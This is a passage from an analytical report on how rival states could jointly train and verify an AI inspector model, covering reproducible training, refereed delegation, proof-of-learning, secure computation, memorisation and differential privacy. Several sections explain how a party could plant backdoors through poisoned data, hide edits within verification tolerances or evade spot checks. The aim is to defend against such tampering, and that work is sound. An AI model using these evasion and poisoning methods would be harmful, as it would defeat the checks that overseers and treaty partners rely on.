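Cryptographers use similar procedures, called parameter ceremonies, on a much larger scale. Some zero-knowledge proof systems need public parameters calculated from a secret number τ that nobody may ever know, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. For the cryptocurrency Zcash, which launched in 2016, a forger could have created coins from nothing. Six participants each contributed a secret factor, so that

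τ = τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τ₆,

and then destroyed it. The forger would have needed all six factors, so one honest participant was enough. Ethereum, a larger network, collected more than 140,000 contributions for its own ceremony in 2023.

A and B have an easier task in one respect. They can publish their seed as soon as they have drawn it, so nobody has to prove that a secret no longer exists. But each participant in a modern ceremony can publish a short proof that its contribution followed the rules, and there is no comparable proof that a dataset is harmless.

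An honest draw does not protect against a flawed design. In 2018 one of Zcash's cryptographers found a mistake in the proof system's design that would have allowed counterfeiting even if all six participants had behaved honestly. The developers fixed the mistake and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

### The training site and the release

If the training takes place in A's data centre, A could alter the numbers in memory during the run. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a way to divide control of a warhead detector, in which the host provides the hardware that handles secret measurements and the inspecting party provides its programming. A and B could similarly train on A's chips with software that B has compiled, but the chips might still not run that software correctly.

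A safer approach would be for each state to run the same training on its own chips and compare hashes along the way. The two runs would have to match exactly, which is difficult on modern AI chips. The cost is manageable. By a rough calculation, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 5 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, two complete runs would cost around $20 million, though a model close to the best of late 2026 would cost far more.

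Comparing hashes at release rules out a swapped file, so the main risk is a late repair. If tests show that the inspector misreads a common type of log, A may offer a few hundred extra training examples to correct it. Those examples could undo all the earlier precautions, so A and B should treat every repair as a new round of training, with the same data checks and a fresh seed.

### Would joint work give away too much?

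The state that is ahead may object that joint development would teach its rival how to build better AI. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating on AI safety: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They judge verification research to be one of the less risky areas, partly because it can often be limited to checking claims that both sides already know about, but they consider shared infrastructure harder.

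A joint inspector belongs partly in the harder category. Its purpose is verification, but building it requires training code, data preparation and engineers who know which methods work. An inspector that can follow a rival's research would also be useful for doing research. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Unlike the training methods of a leading AI company, those locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

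A and B could reduce the transfer by starting from a published open-weight model and using only published methods. Neither state would then learn much that wasn't already public. The Open Skies Treaty used a similar compromise, allowing states to fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. However, A and B's inspector would trail the best models by at least some months.

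Limiting A's contribution also creates a problem for B. If A knows how to make the inspector harder to deceive but keeps the method secret, B can't tell whether A is protecting its technology or preserving a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open development with rewards, which would help because outsiders might find the weakness A had left in place. But they would have to find it before the two states certified the model, whereas A could exploit it for as long as the inspector remained in service.

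## How can both sides check that the agreed training produced these weights?

In the simplest check, A and B each run the agreed training on their own chips, then compare hashes of the final weights. If the hashes match, B knows that A did not alter the file, because B has made the same file itself without relying on A's chips, engineers or data centre. Two runs of a 70-billion-weight model would cost about $20 million, which both states could afford. However, two runs normally produce different weights, even when both sides follow the agreed procedure.

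### Why two honest runs disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round away the rest, so the order of additions can change a total. On a machine that keeps three digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101.

Training consists largely of sums with thousands of terms, and AI chips split each sum among many units working in parallel. The split depends on the type of chip and the number of chips. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) spread a language model across four chips instead of two, and some of its predictions changed before training began.

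Differences in hardware and software can also make repeated training produce different weights. According to *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, and some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. The same seed produces different random numbers on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip and an ordinary processor. Standard software also changes the order of the training examples when the number of chips changes.

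These differences grow during training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software and seed. Each type gave the same result every time, but the three results differed. If A and B compare hashes, a difference in one digit of one weight looks the same as a completely different model. They could instead measure the distance between their weights and accept a small one, but A could then hide a small alteration within the tolerance.

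### Making the runs match

One remedy is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of basic operations that does this. With RepOps, training a model with a billion weights took 67% longer on one Nvidia chip and 374% longer on an older one, and the library worked on only one chip at a time.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the same company, Gensyn, extended the method to clusters and used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Training took about a month on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on a single Nvidia chip, Apple computer or ordinary processor and get exactly the published result. But training was five to seven times slower than with standard software, partly because every machine has to behave like the least capable one. If A has better chips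 than B, A would have to give up any feature that B's chips could not imitate.

Srivastava and colleagues let the chips add in any order but control the rounding. The trainer computes with extra digits and rounds after each layer. Rounding removes most small differences between chips, but a few values fall close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the checker's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the checker copies that choice in these cases. This gave exact matches across the three chip types for an image model and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The trainer's run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the checker's 1.3 to 1.7 times. For GPT-2, the trainer also had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding records per step.

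However, recorded rounding gives A some freedom. B had to copy about 20 to 25 rounding choices per step, and with *n* such choices A could in principle pick among 2ⁿ models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that A could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, since all these models come from the correct data and differ very little, but they leave open what a determined attacker might achieve. This freedom would partly undo the benefit of a jointly drawn seed, because A could again secretly choose among many versions.

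Rhyner and colleagues avoid rounding altogether in most sums. Their method, CertiSum, applies to training with 4-bit numbers, which can take only a few values, such as ½, 1, 1½ and 2, multiplied by a shared power of two. Every product in a sum is then a whole number of some small unit. If the products are *a*₁*b*₁, *a*₂*b*₂ and so on in that unit, the software checks whether

*T* = |*a*₁*b*₁| + |*a*₂*b*₂| + … + |*aₖbₖ*| < 2²⁴.

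The chip's running total holds 24 binary digits. When *T* is below the limit, every partial total fits, so the chip never rounds and the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In one test, about 99% of the results needed no more than 24 digits. The software uses slower exact arithmetic where the check on *T* fails, and for some operations that are likely to fail it often.

With this method, an 8-billion-weight model stayed identical on AMD and Nvidia chips through 200 training steps. On the larger inputs tested, training was 12% to 61% slower than ordinary 4-bit training. The method suits rivals particularly well because an exact sum has only one correct answer, so A and B could each write their own software for their own chips and still expect the same weights. But 200 steps is a short test, and the AI chips in all these experiments were American designs. If B trains on Huawei's chips,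 somebody would first have to show that the method works on them.

A state could also leave the original run unchanged and emulate its chips afterwards. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes software that reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications bit for bit on ordinary processors. Its users need to know only which type of chip did the work. Ordinary processors are too slow to repeat a large training run, but they could check a single disputed multiplication. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that the outputs of finished models can also be repeated exactly at full speed if the operator records the hardware and the order of operations. The exception is software that uses atomic additions, in which parallel units add to a total as soon as each is ready, so the order depends on timing. According to Rhyner and colleagues, these are common in training. A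 would therefore have to choose training software that allows a later replay.

### Finding the step where two runs part

Even with these precautions, the two hashes may differ. One side may have cheated, but Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard* that bugs and hardware glitches can also corrupt a long run without being noticed until much later. They compare runs bit by bit to locate such faults. A and B need a similar procedure that also shows which of them made the error.

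Cryptographers call one such procedure refereed delegation. Suppose training takes one million steps, and both states have saved a hash of the weights, and of the training program's other working values, after each step. They started from the same file, so their hashes match at step 0, but they differ at step 1,000,000. The referee asks both for the hash at step 500,000. If these match, the runs parted in the second half; if not, they parted in the first. The referee then asks for the hash at the midpoint of that half, and so on. Each round halves the range, and since

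2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

Twenty rounds are enough for the two sides to find two neighbouring training steps where their hashes match at the first and differ at the second. By then they will have sent 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes in all. The referee recomputes only the second step, starting from the training state both sides accept. Because their hashes for that step differ, at least one side must have got it wrong.

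In the OPEN-1B run, hashing after every step added about six seconds to steps that typically took 28. Verde therefore saves hashes less often and compares more of them per round. If each state divides the range into 100 parts each round, the range narrows from a million steps to 10,000, then 100, then one, so three rounds are enough. Each state has to rerun about 1% of the training to produce the missing hashes. It also has to store 100 checkpoints, which are complete copies of the training state. For a model with 70 billion weights, these could take up more than 80 terabytes.

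A single step of a large model may still be too much work for the referee, so Verde narrows the search within the step to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If the two sides disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the agreed program. If they disagree about an input, each must show that its version belongs to the training state they both accepted earlier. The referee does the arithmetic only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

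The procedure guarantees the right answer if at least one party is honest. A and B each know whether they themselves are honest, so each can rely on the result without trusting the other. Outsiders need to believe only that the two rivals are not colluding. A and B may not know a referee they both trust, but the disputed operation is small enough for each of them, and several other governments, to compute, which could help B show its allies that A broke the protocol. Srivastava and colleagues add that a trainer who refuses to hand over a requested hash in time should fail the audit, because A could otherwise stall once the search approached the altered step.

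Verde's rule for accepting a result needs to change for rivals, because if both parties cheat in different ways, it exposes one and accepts the other's false result. A and B should certify a model only when their hashes match. If the hashes differ, they should use the referee to find the error, then run the training again from that point.

### Proof-of-learning and its successors

B may be unable to repeat the whole run, perhaps because it has too few chips. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a check that needs less computation, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and the order of its data during training. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and accepts the record if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. To save effort, it can pick the pairs between which the weights changed most, since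 a forged record should contain unusually large changes.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers prove that they owned a model. A thief would have to forge a plausible training record, which the researchers argued would take at least as much computing as honest training. Later that year, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that take less. In one method, the forger invents intermediate checkpoints so close together that every step falls within the verifier's tolerance.

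Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that a verifier could defeat that forgery by checking shorter stretches of training. But they also built forgeries that took less computation and worked more reliably. Because the verifier checked the largest jumps, a forger could control which parts it examined by putting large but genuine jumps in the record. The researchers concluded that nobody could make the method provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

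Exact repetition removes the tolerance that many of these forgeries exploit, but it leaves another weakness. The original scheme was meant to stop someone who wanted to avoid the cost of training, whereas A would gladly pay for several full training runs to get an inspector it controlled.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had this stronger opponent in mind. They wanted to verify which data a trainer had used, and they relied on the fact that a model briefly remembers its most recent examples better than others. Let *L*(*d*, *W*) be the error that a model with weights *W* makes on example *d*. The verifier computes

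*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on examples kept out of training − *L*(*d*, *W*),

which should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on *d*. If A claims to have used a batch of data but the next checkpoint shows no such jump, A probably skipped it or invented the checkpoint. In experiments on GPT-2, testing 1% of the data was enough to expose invented checkpoints and batches from which the trainer had left out some of the data. These tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training.

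They also stop a trainer from choosing the initial weights, which could let it claim that training began at, or very near, the finished model. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one bit of one document gives different starting weights and a different order of examples. A and B's joint seed has the same effect, provided they fix the data first.

The memory test cannot find data that A used but did not declare, because B has no copy to test. Large additions leave other signs, such as an unusual change in the weights, which B can investigate by repeating that part of the training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor, which is the attack that B has most reason to fear. As few as 250 poisoned documents have been enough to plant one.

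It also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the data does not exist in advance. Developers now widely use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason and act as agents, and A and B might want it for an inspector that has to search archives. Exact repetition can cover reinforcement learning, because a rerun generates the same attempts. The vLLM documentation page *Reproducibility* gives settings for bit-for-bit repeatable reinforcement learning, with a half-billion-weight model as its example.

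### Why spot checks are weak

With exact repetition, B could rerun part of the training and compare hashes. Suppose A publishes the hashes of all its checkpoints, which divide the run into 1,000 segments. B then chooses 300 at random and repeats them. If A altered *k* segments, B's chance of choosing at least one of these is

*P* = 1 − C(1000 − *k*, 300) / C(1000, 300),

where C again counts the possible choices. For ten altered segments this is about 97%, but for one it is only 30%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered segment, B would have to repeat 950 of them, which costs nearly as much as repeating the whole run.

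The successor to proof-of-learning described in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) has the same weakness. In the paper's experiments, a verifier rechecked 50 of 1,000 stages, which took 6.1% of the training time, and caught every forger who had faked the whole record. The only attack that sometimes succeeded was one in which the trainer did part of the work honestly. A customer who fears paying for work that nobody did can reasonably accept that risk, because a trainer has to skip many stages to save much money. But A isn't trying to save money and needs to alter very little.

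A segment covering a thousandth of OPEN-1B's training would contain about 400 million tokens, or some 295,000 documents of average length. If A slipped 250 poisoned documents into it, they would make up less than 0.1% of the segment. A backdoor planted in one short burst might not survive the rest of the training, but A could choose one of the last segments and test the result in private before publishing any hashes.

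A 30% chance of detection might still deter some cheating. If A would lose 50 by being caught, in the units of the earlier example, its expected loss is 15, which is more than the 10 it would gain from one forbidden run. But a corrupted inspector could hide every forbidden run for as long as it remained in service, and two runs would bring A 20, more than the expected loss.

B is better off checking every segment, and it can do so faster than A trained the model. A had to complete the steps in order, but B can rerun the segments at the same time on separate machines, starting each from a saved checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues propose that volunteers share the checking of OPEN-1B in this way. The volunteers would need a list of who checks what, because if they made 80,957 checks on steps chosen at random, about 37% of the steps would remain unchecked. A and B could divide the work among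 laboratories that B trusts, though each laboratory would need chips or software that give exactly the same results as A's.

### Proving the training without showing it

In all these methods, the checker sees the data and the weights. This is acceptable for most of a jointly built inspector, since both states already have them. If A wants to contribute secret training examples, it could try to give B a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the agreed training program on data it had committed to.

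Such proofs are still extremely expensive for training from scratch. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Srivastava and colleagues put Kaizen's time at 22 minutes for a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the computation itself. On that basis, proving a $10 million training run would cost at least $100 billion. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still considered it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model.

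Fine-tuning is more manageable to prove. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents proofs for LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains small tables of numbers that modify its behaviour. In tests on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, one Nvidia A100 chip took two to four minutes to prove a training step on a single example, and another three to nine minutes to produce the commitments the proof relies on. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

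At the slowest of these speeds, generating proofs for 50,000 training examples would take about 11,000 chip-hours, or around $22,000 at $2 an hour. B would need about two days to check them all on one machine. A state could easily afford this, but the estimate assumes that training goes through the examples once, one at a time. The published timings cover single steps, and A would also have to prove that each step began where the last one ended. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic in place of the usual rounding, so A would have to train the tables in that arithmetic too.

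Liang and colleagues offer a proof that takes less computation, but it covers the finished model's test score, not its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves what score the hidden model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. This stops the trainer from adjusting the model after seeing the test, but a model with a backdoor could still pass.

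A could also train inside trusted execution environments, where the chips sign a record of what they ran. This would be much faster than a proof, but Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantee is lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. A would own thousands of these chips and could take its time trying to extract a key.

### What a matching hash proves

If A and B both run the whole training and get the same hash, each has excellent evidence that the weights came from the agreed code, data and seed. A cannot have secretly added a document, edited a weight or swapped the file during training, whereas no inspection of the finished weights could rule out such tampering.

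Getting the same weights from a rerun is not evidence that the recipe is clean. If A hid poisoned documents in the agreed dataset, B's run will reproduce the backdoor exactly. It will also reproduce the effects of a malicious connection in the architecture or a flaw in the training code. Donaghy and colleagues similarly say that their audit does not remove bias but shows an auditor exactly what went into the model. After a match, B can concentrate on the recipe, knowing that it contains everything that could have shaped the weights.

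The two runs could also share a fault outside the recipe. If both states used RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library, an error in it would affect both runs in the same way. A flaw in a chip that both had bought from the same manufacturer would do the same. Independent software on different makers' chips would make a shared fault much less likely. This is another advantage of using exact sums instead of a fixed order of addition, which both sides have to copy from one library.

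### Starting from somebody else's model

A and B may well prefer to fine-tune an existing open-weight model on a few tens of thousands of examples. Both could quickly repeat the fine-tuning exactly, and matching hashes of the resulting weights would prove that these examples turned the base model into the inspector, though they would prove nothing about the base model itself.

In Jia and colleagues' scheme, a run that starts from an existing model needs a valid proof for that model too, and so on back to randomly initialized weights. Later methods often prove only the latest run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, takes the hash of the starting model as given. Its proof shows that the trainer began with that file, but not who made the file or whether its contents are safe. With LoRA, the final model still contains every weight of the base model, including any that implement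 a backdoor.

Hardly any base model has a complete chain. OPEN-1B does, but it is too weak to be useful as an inspector. It gets 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Exact training was so slow that Donaghy and colleagues used only a tenth as much text as the developers of a comparable open model.

With a fully open model such as OLMo or Apertus, B could repeat parts of the training and check whether the result is close to the published weights. Like other proof-of-learning, this check has to allow for small differences, and somebody could have hidden a small change within that tolerance. Imitating old chips more accurately may narrow the tolerance, but if the original software used atomic additions and nobody recorded their order, an exact replay may be impossible even on the original machines.

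That leaves A and B with two reasonable choices. They can pick a base model that predates any plan for an inspector and accept its age in place of proof of its origin, or they can train a new base model in a repeatable way. With a slowdown like OPEN-1B's, training a model with 70 billion weights would cost each state $50 million to $70 million instead of $10 million. If CertiSum's smaller slowdown held for a complete run, it would cost $11 million to $16 million. Either amount is small compared with what the leading AI companies spend. The more serious drawback is that the new model would probably be weaker than the best open-weight models, so A and B would have to decide how many violations they were willing to miss in order to know where every weight came from.

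## How can rivals train and test on examples that would reveal secrets?

Whichever base model A and B choose, they have to teach it to recognise violations, and the most useful examples are secret. A's real training logs show what lawful work looks like, but they also reveal the methods that give A its lead. Examples of cheating are just as sensitive. Suppose B once caught A splitting a forbidden training run into forty small ones, each below the size limit. If B adds that case to the training data, A will learn that B noticed, and perhaps how. Anyone else who reads it will learn a way to evade the agreement.

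Tests have the same drawback. A learns from each test case something that B knows how to look for, and may guess that B cannot detect whatever the tests leave out. But if the examples stay secret, A can supply misleading ones. If every lawful log from A used the same odd naming scheme, the inspector might learn to treat that scheme as a sign that a log is lawful.

### A neural network for inspecting warheads

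Nuclear-weapon states face an extreme form of this problem, since none of them would let a rival train a network on measurements of its real warheads. Many proposed instruments instead compare each warhead with a reference warhead. Yan and Glaser think the most fundamental challenge of this approach is establishing that the reference warhead is genuine.

In 2014 Glaser and two colleagues proposed a way to make the comparison without recording any secrets. Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, *N*, without revealing *N*. She prepares two buckets that she says already hold 100 − *N* marbles each. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts. If both buckets hold 100, he learns nothing about *N*. If the cups differ and Alice has adjusted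 the buckets to hide it, Bob has an even chance of choosing the pairing that exposes her, so she goes undetected for *n* rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ. For warheads, neutron detectors replace the buckets, and the host presets them to cancel the pattern the reference warhead would produce. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of the protocol experimentally.

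This protocol still needs a reference warhead. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, propose replacing it with a neural network. Their team, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, sets out these steps:

1. The host declares data about its nuclear material.
2. The inspecting party builds computer models from the declaration, under the host's supervision.
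3. Both sides simulate how neutrons would pass through genuine and fake objects, and train the network on the results.
4. They seal the trained program together.
5. They jointly prepare and number a stock of plastic rods and neutron detectors. The inspecting party picks some at random, and the host checks that the numbers match.
6. The host fills some of the 400 holes in a plastic plate with rods, in a random pattern that it keeps secret. The plate stands between the object and the detectors.
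7. The inspecting party switches on a neutron source, and the network labels the detector counts "genuine" or "fake".

The plate scatters the neutrons. In the simulations, the counts showed the object's outline without the plate but not with it.

Lyu and colleagues ran simulations of genuine warheads, fakes with diluted or missing nuclear material, and loose pieces of material. One warhead model came from a simplified design that academics published in 1990. The team said it could not release the data for its other warhead designs or for the loose pieces, so outsiders cannot repeat the work. The paper's evidence is a set of simulated detector readings that look different for genuine and fake objects. It includes no measurements of real objects and no accuracy figure.

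Other accounts of the results are unreliable. The paper's English abstract says the network identified the fakes as true warheads, which would mean it had failed. The Chinese text describes them as fakes with readings completely different from genuine ones, so the abstract probably contains a drafting error. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* reports millions of simulated components and "extremely high accuracy", but neither claim appears in the paper. The article also says the team still has to persuade other countries to accept the system and convince Chinese military leaders that it would not leak secrets.

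The design has weaknesses that more simulation would not fix. Lyu and colleagues want the network to accept loose pieces as genuine if they contain the right material, because this shows that it ignores the secret design. But a host could then present loose material and keep the warhead. Repeated rounds also give less protection than in the marble game, where Bob can catch Alice because she cannot prepare for both pairings. A fake that exploits a blind spot in the network might pass with every plate. The plate also cannot hide the strength of the signal, because the network partly relies on it, so an inspecting party that sees the counts could probably learn something about the quantity of material.

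The host's declaration poses the original dilemma again. If the host declares exact designs, the inspecting party sees them while building the models, but if the host declares only rough data, the network may train on objects unlike the real ones. Lyu and colleagues do not say how detailed the declaration should be.

### Invented and outdated examples

A and B could use simulated examples too, and they have several alternatives. Differential privacy, the last entry in the table, supplements the other methods.

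| Method | What it hides, and from whom | Main cost | Can poisoned examples pass unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated examples | Real records, from everyone | Less realism | Less easily, since both sides can read them all |
| Outdated or declassified cases | Current records, from everyone | Poor coverage of new techniques | Less easily, but the owner chooses what to release |
| Secure multi-party computation | Each side's examples, from the other | Very slow training | Yes |
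| Federated learning | Raw files, but not reliably their contents, from the other side | Little extra computing | Yes |
| Sealed joint facility | The examples, from people on both sides | A site and computers that both trust | Less easily, if each side can screen the data inside |
| Differential privacy | Each single example's influence, from anyone with the weights | A weaker model | Yes |

Simulation works well for neutrons because both sides know the physics. No known equations describe how an engineer would disguise the purpose of a training run, so A and B would have to invent logs and messages.

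Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, faced a similar problem when they built a classifier to find worrying user conversations about nuclear weapons. NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. So NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test prompts, and NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.

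In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. In real use, where harmful conversations are rare, it raised some false alarms, for instance about discussions of news from the Middle East. Another system, which summarised flagged conversations together, correctly identified those discussions as harmless. A and B should likewise expect an inspector that does well on invented logs to accuse some honest engineers. They also have a problem that NNSA, as Anthropic's partner, did not have. If B gives A a list of warning signs, A learns what to avoid.

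Physical stand-ins have similar limits. According to Yan and Glaser, Britain and Norway developed their joint device with a mock bomb that used two ordinary gamma-ray sources in place of plutonium. This let the engineers work without discussing secrets, but they still had to try the device on real plutonium later.

Outdated records would be more realistic than invented ones. A could release logs from runs three years ago, since its competitors have probably learned those methods by now. To stop A from choosing only convenient logs, B could ask it to commit to its whole archive now and release a random selection after an agreed delay. However, an inspector trained on old logs would know least about the newest techniques, which A has the most reason to hide.

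### Training on data that the other side cannot read

Secure multi-party computation would let A and B train on current records without showing them to each other. It splits each secret number into two shares, each of which looks random on its own. For example, in arithmetic that wraps round at 100, A could split 42 by keeping 77 and giving B 65, since 77 + 65 = 142, which wraps round to 42. Each party's computer can add its own shares without contacting the other, but the two must exchange messages whenever they multiply two secret numbers, which makes training slow.

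*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model this way on four tasks. One party supplied the examples, and the other received the trained LoRA tables. Accuracy came within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. On one task, the method ran 26 times faster than fine-tuning the whole model under the same protection.

Xie and colleagues also found that partial secrecy does not work. Earlier methods showed the data's owner some intermediate results from each training step. After one step on 32 examples, the owner could build a copy of the other party's tables that gave the same answer on 99.2% of test inputs.

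The protocol's guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that a third party, colluding with neither, supplies random numbers in advance. A and B cannot rely on each other to follow the protocol, and they would struggle to find such a third party. The guarantee also does not cover what the finished tables reveal. Because neither state can read the other's examples, A could slip in poisoned ones.

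Federated learning takes much less computation. Each party trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights, which a coordinator averages. But these changes can reveal the data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant could recover up to 80.2% of the others' training sentences word for word. The attacker had to separate the contributions of several participants. With only two, A could subtract its own contribution from the average and be left with B's.

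In *FlexOlmo* (2025), a related approach, each owner trains part of a model on its own data and contributes the finished weights. Its developers could still extract some of the data and recommend differential privacy for anything sensitive.

A sealed joint facility would make poisoning easier to catch. A and B would bring their examples to a guarded site, train the inspector there and destroy the storage afterwards. Staff who read the other side's files would remember them, but each state could bring an AI model to screen the files and report only the file numbers of suspicious ones. The states would have to limit these reports, because choosing which ten files out of 10,000 to flag can convey about 111 bits, more than the 80 that Rowstron allows in a whole inspection session. The limits on vetoing examples of violations would apply here too.

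### What the weights remember

All three methods are meant to protect the examples during training. Afterwards, both states receive the weights, which may contain some of the examples. The filter on verdicts doesn't protect those examples, because each state can run its own copy of the inspector without the filter.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a text if its weights store the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) stresses that a memorised text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it. It cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. At those rates, an inspector that A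 and B trained on 50,000 secret examples would memorise 50 to 5,000 of them.

The amount of training text that models memorise varies greatly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models did not memorise most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from its opening words. Safeguards do not reliably prevent people from extracting memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, obtained long passages from four commercial models, though most of their attempts yielded 10% of a book or less.

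A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. A famous book probably appears many times, while a secret log might appear only once, which should help A. But fine-tuning usually goes over a small set of examples several times, and models easily memorise such small sets, according to *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025).

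Morris and colleagues also showed how much someone can learn by comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. They searched public web text for documents that would change the original weights in the same direction as the unknown training data had. A model trained on the documents they chose sorted news articles with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real data. If the inspector started from an open-weight model, B could make the same comparison and might learn what kinds of cases A had supplied, even if it recovered none of A's logs. *WARP* (2026) likewise used the weights of small models to estimate the mix of datasets they were trained on.

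Training the inspector to refuse questions about its examples would not solve the problem. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Zhang, Bi and Hu (2026) found that further fine-tuning can recover private facts that a model no longer gives when asked. In one comparison, it raised the share of facts recovered from 42% to 63% in a model that had previously trained on those facts, but did not raise it in a matched model that had not.

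Some claims about extracting training data are exaggerated. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) describes experiments in which attempts to reconstruct training data produced plausible examples that had never been in it. Cooper notes that researchers usually require a match of about 37 words as evidence of memorisation, and criticises a study that counted five-word matches. Shorter matches may be coincidences, so the standard is sensible for evidence, but A should not treat it as a safety limit, because a secret such as an encryption key can be much shorter.

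A and B could keep the most sensitive examples out of the weights. Language models can also learn from examples in their input, so A could supply a few secret reference cases inside the sealed inspection computer, which its operators would wipe afterwards. B would need a way to check that the cases were not misleading.

### Hiding individual examples in noise

Differential privacy limits how much the weights can reveal about any one example. At each training step, the program restricts how far a single example can move the weights and then adds random noise. Let *M* be the training program, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ in one example, and *S* any set of possible results. The guarantee is that

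Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding one example can make a result at most about 11% more likely, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, it can make it nearly 3,000 times as likely.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured how well these settings protect training data in practice. They scored each attack by how often it ranked a real training example above one the model had not seen, so guessing would score 50%. Their strongest attack averaged 98% to 100% without differential privacy, 73% to 78% at ε = 8, and 61% to 64% at ε = 0.1. They recommend values below 0.1. The attack works best for someone who can train a comparison model from the same base on similar data, which A and B could both do.

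That much noise makes a model less capable. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with a billion weights, was trained with differential privacy from the start, at ε = 2. Its developers found no memorised text in a sample of about a million training sequences, but they judged it about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. On one trivia test it scored 11%, compared with 40% for a newer ordinary model of the same size. An inspector has another reason to avoid heavy noise, because it may need to learn from a violation that occurs only once in the data.

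The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears more than once. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens separately, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times. For seven copies, ε can add up to 14, and *e*¹⁴ is more than a million. If A's best training technique appears in thousands of its logs, differential privacy will hardly hide it. For the same reason, differential privacy cannot stop a poisoner who inserts many examples. Even at ε = 0.1 per example, 250 poisoned examples have a combined ε of 25, which puts no meaningful limit on their effect.

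### Keeping the test cases secret

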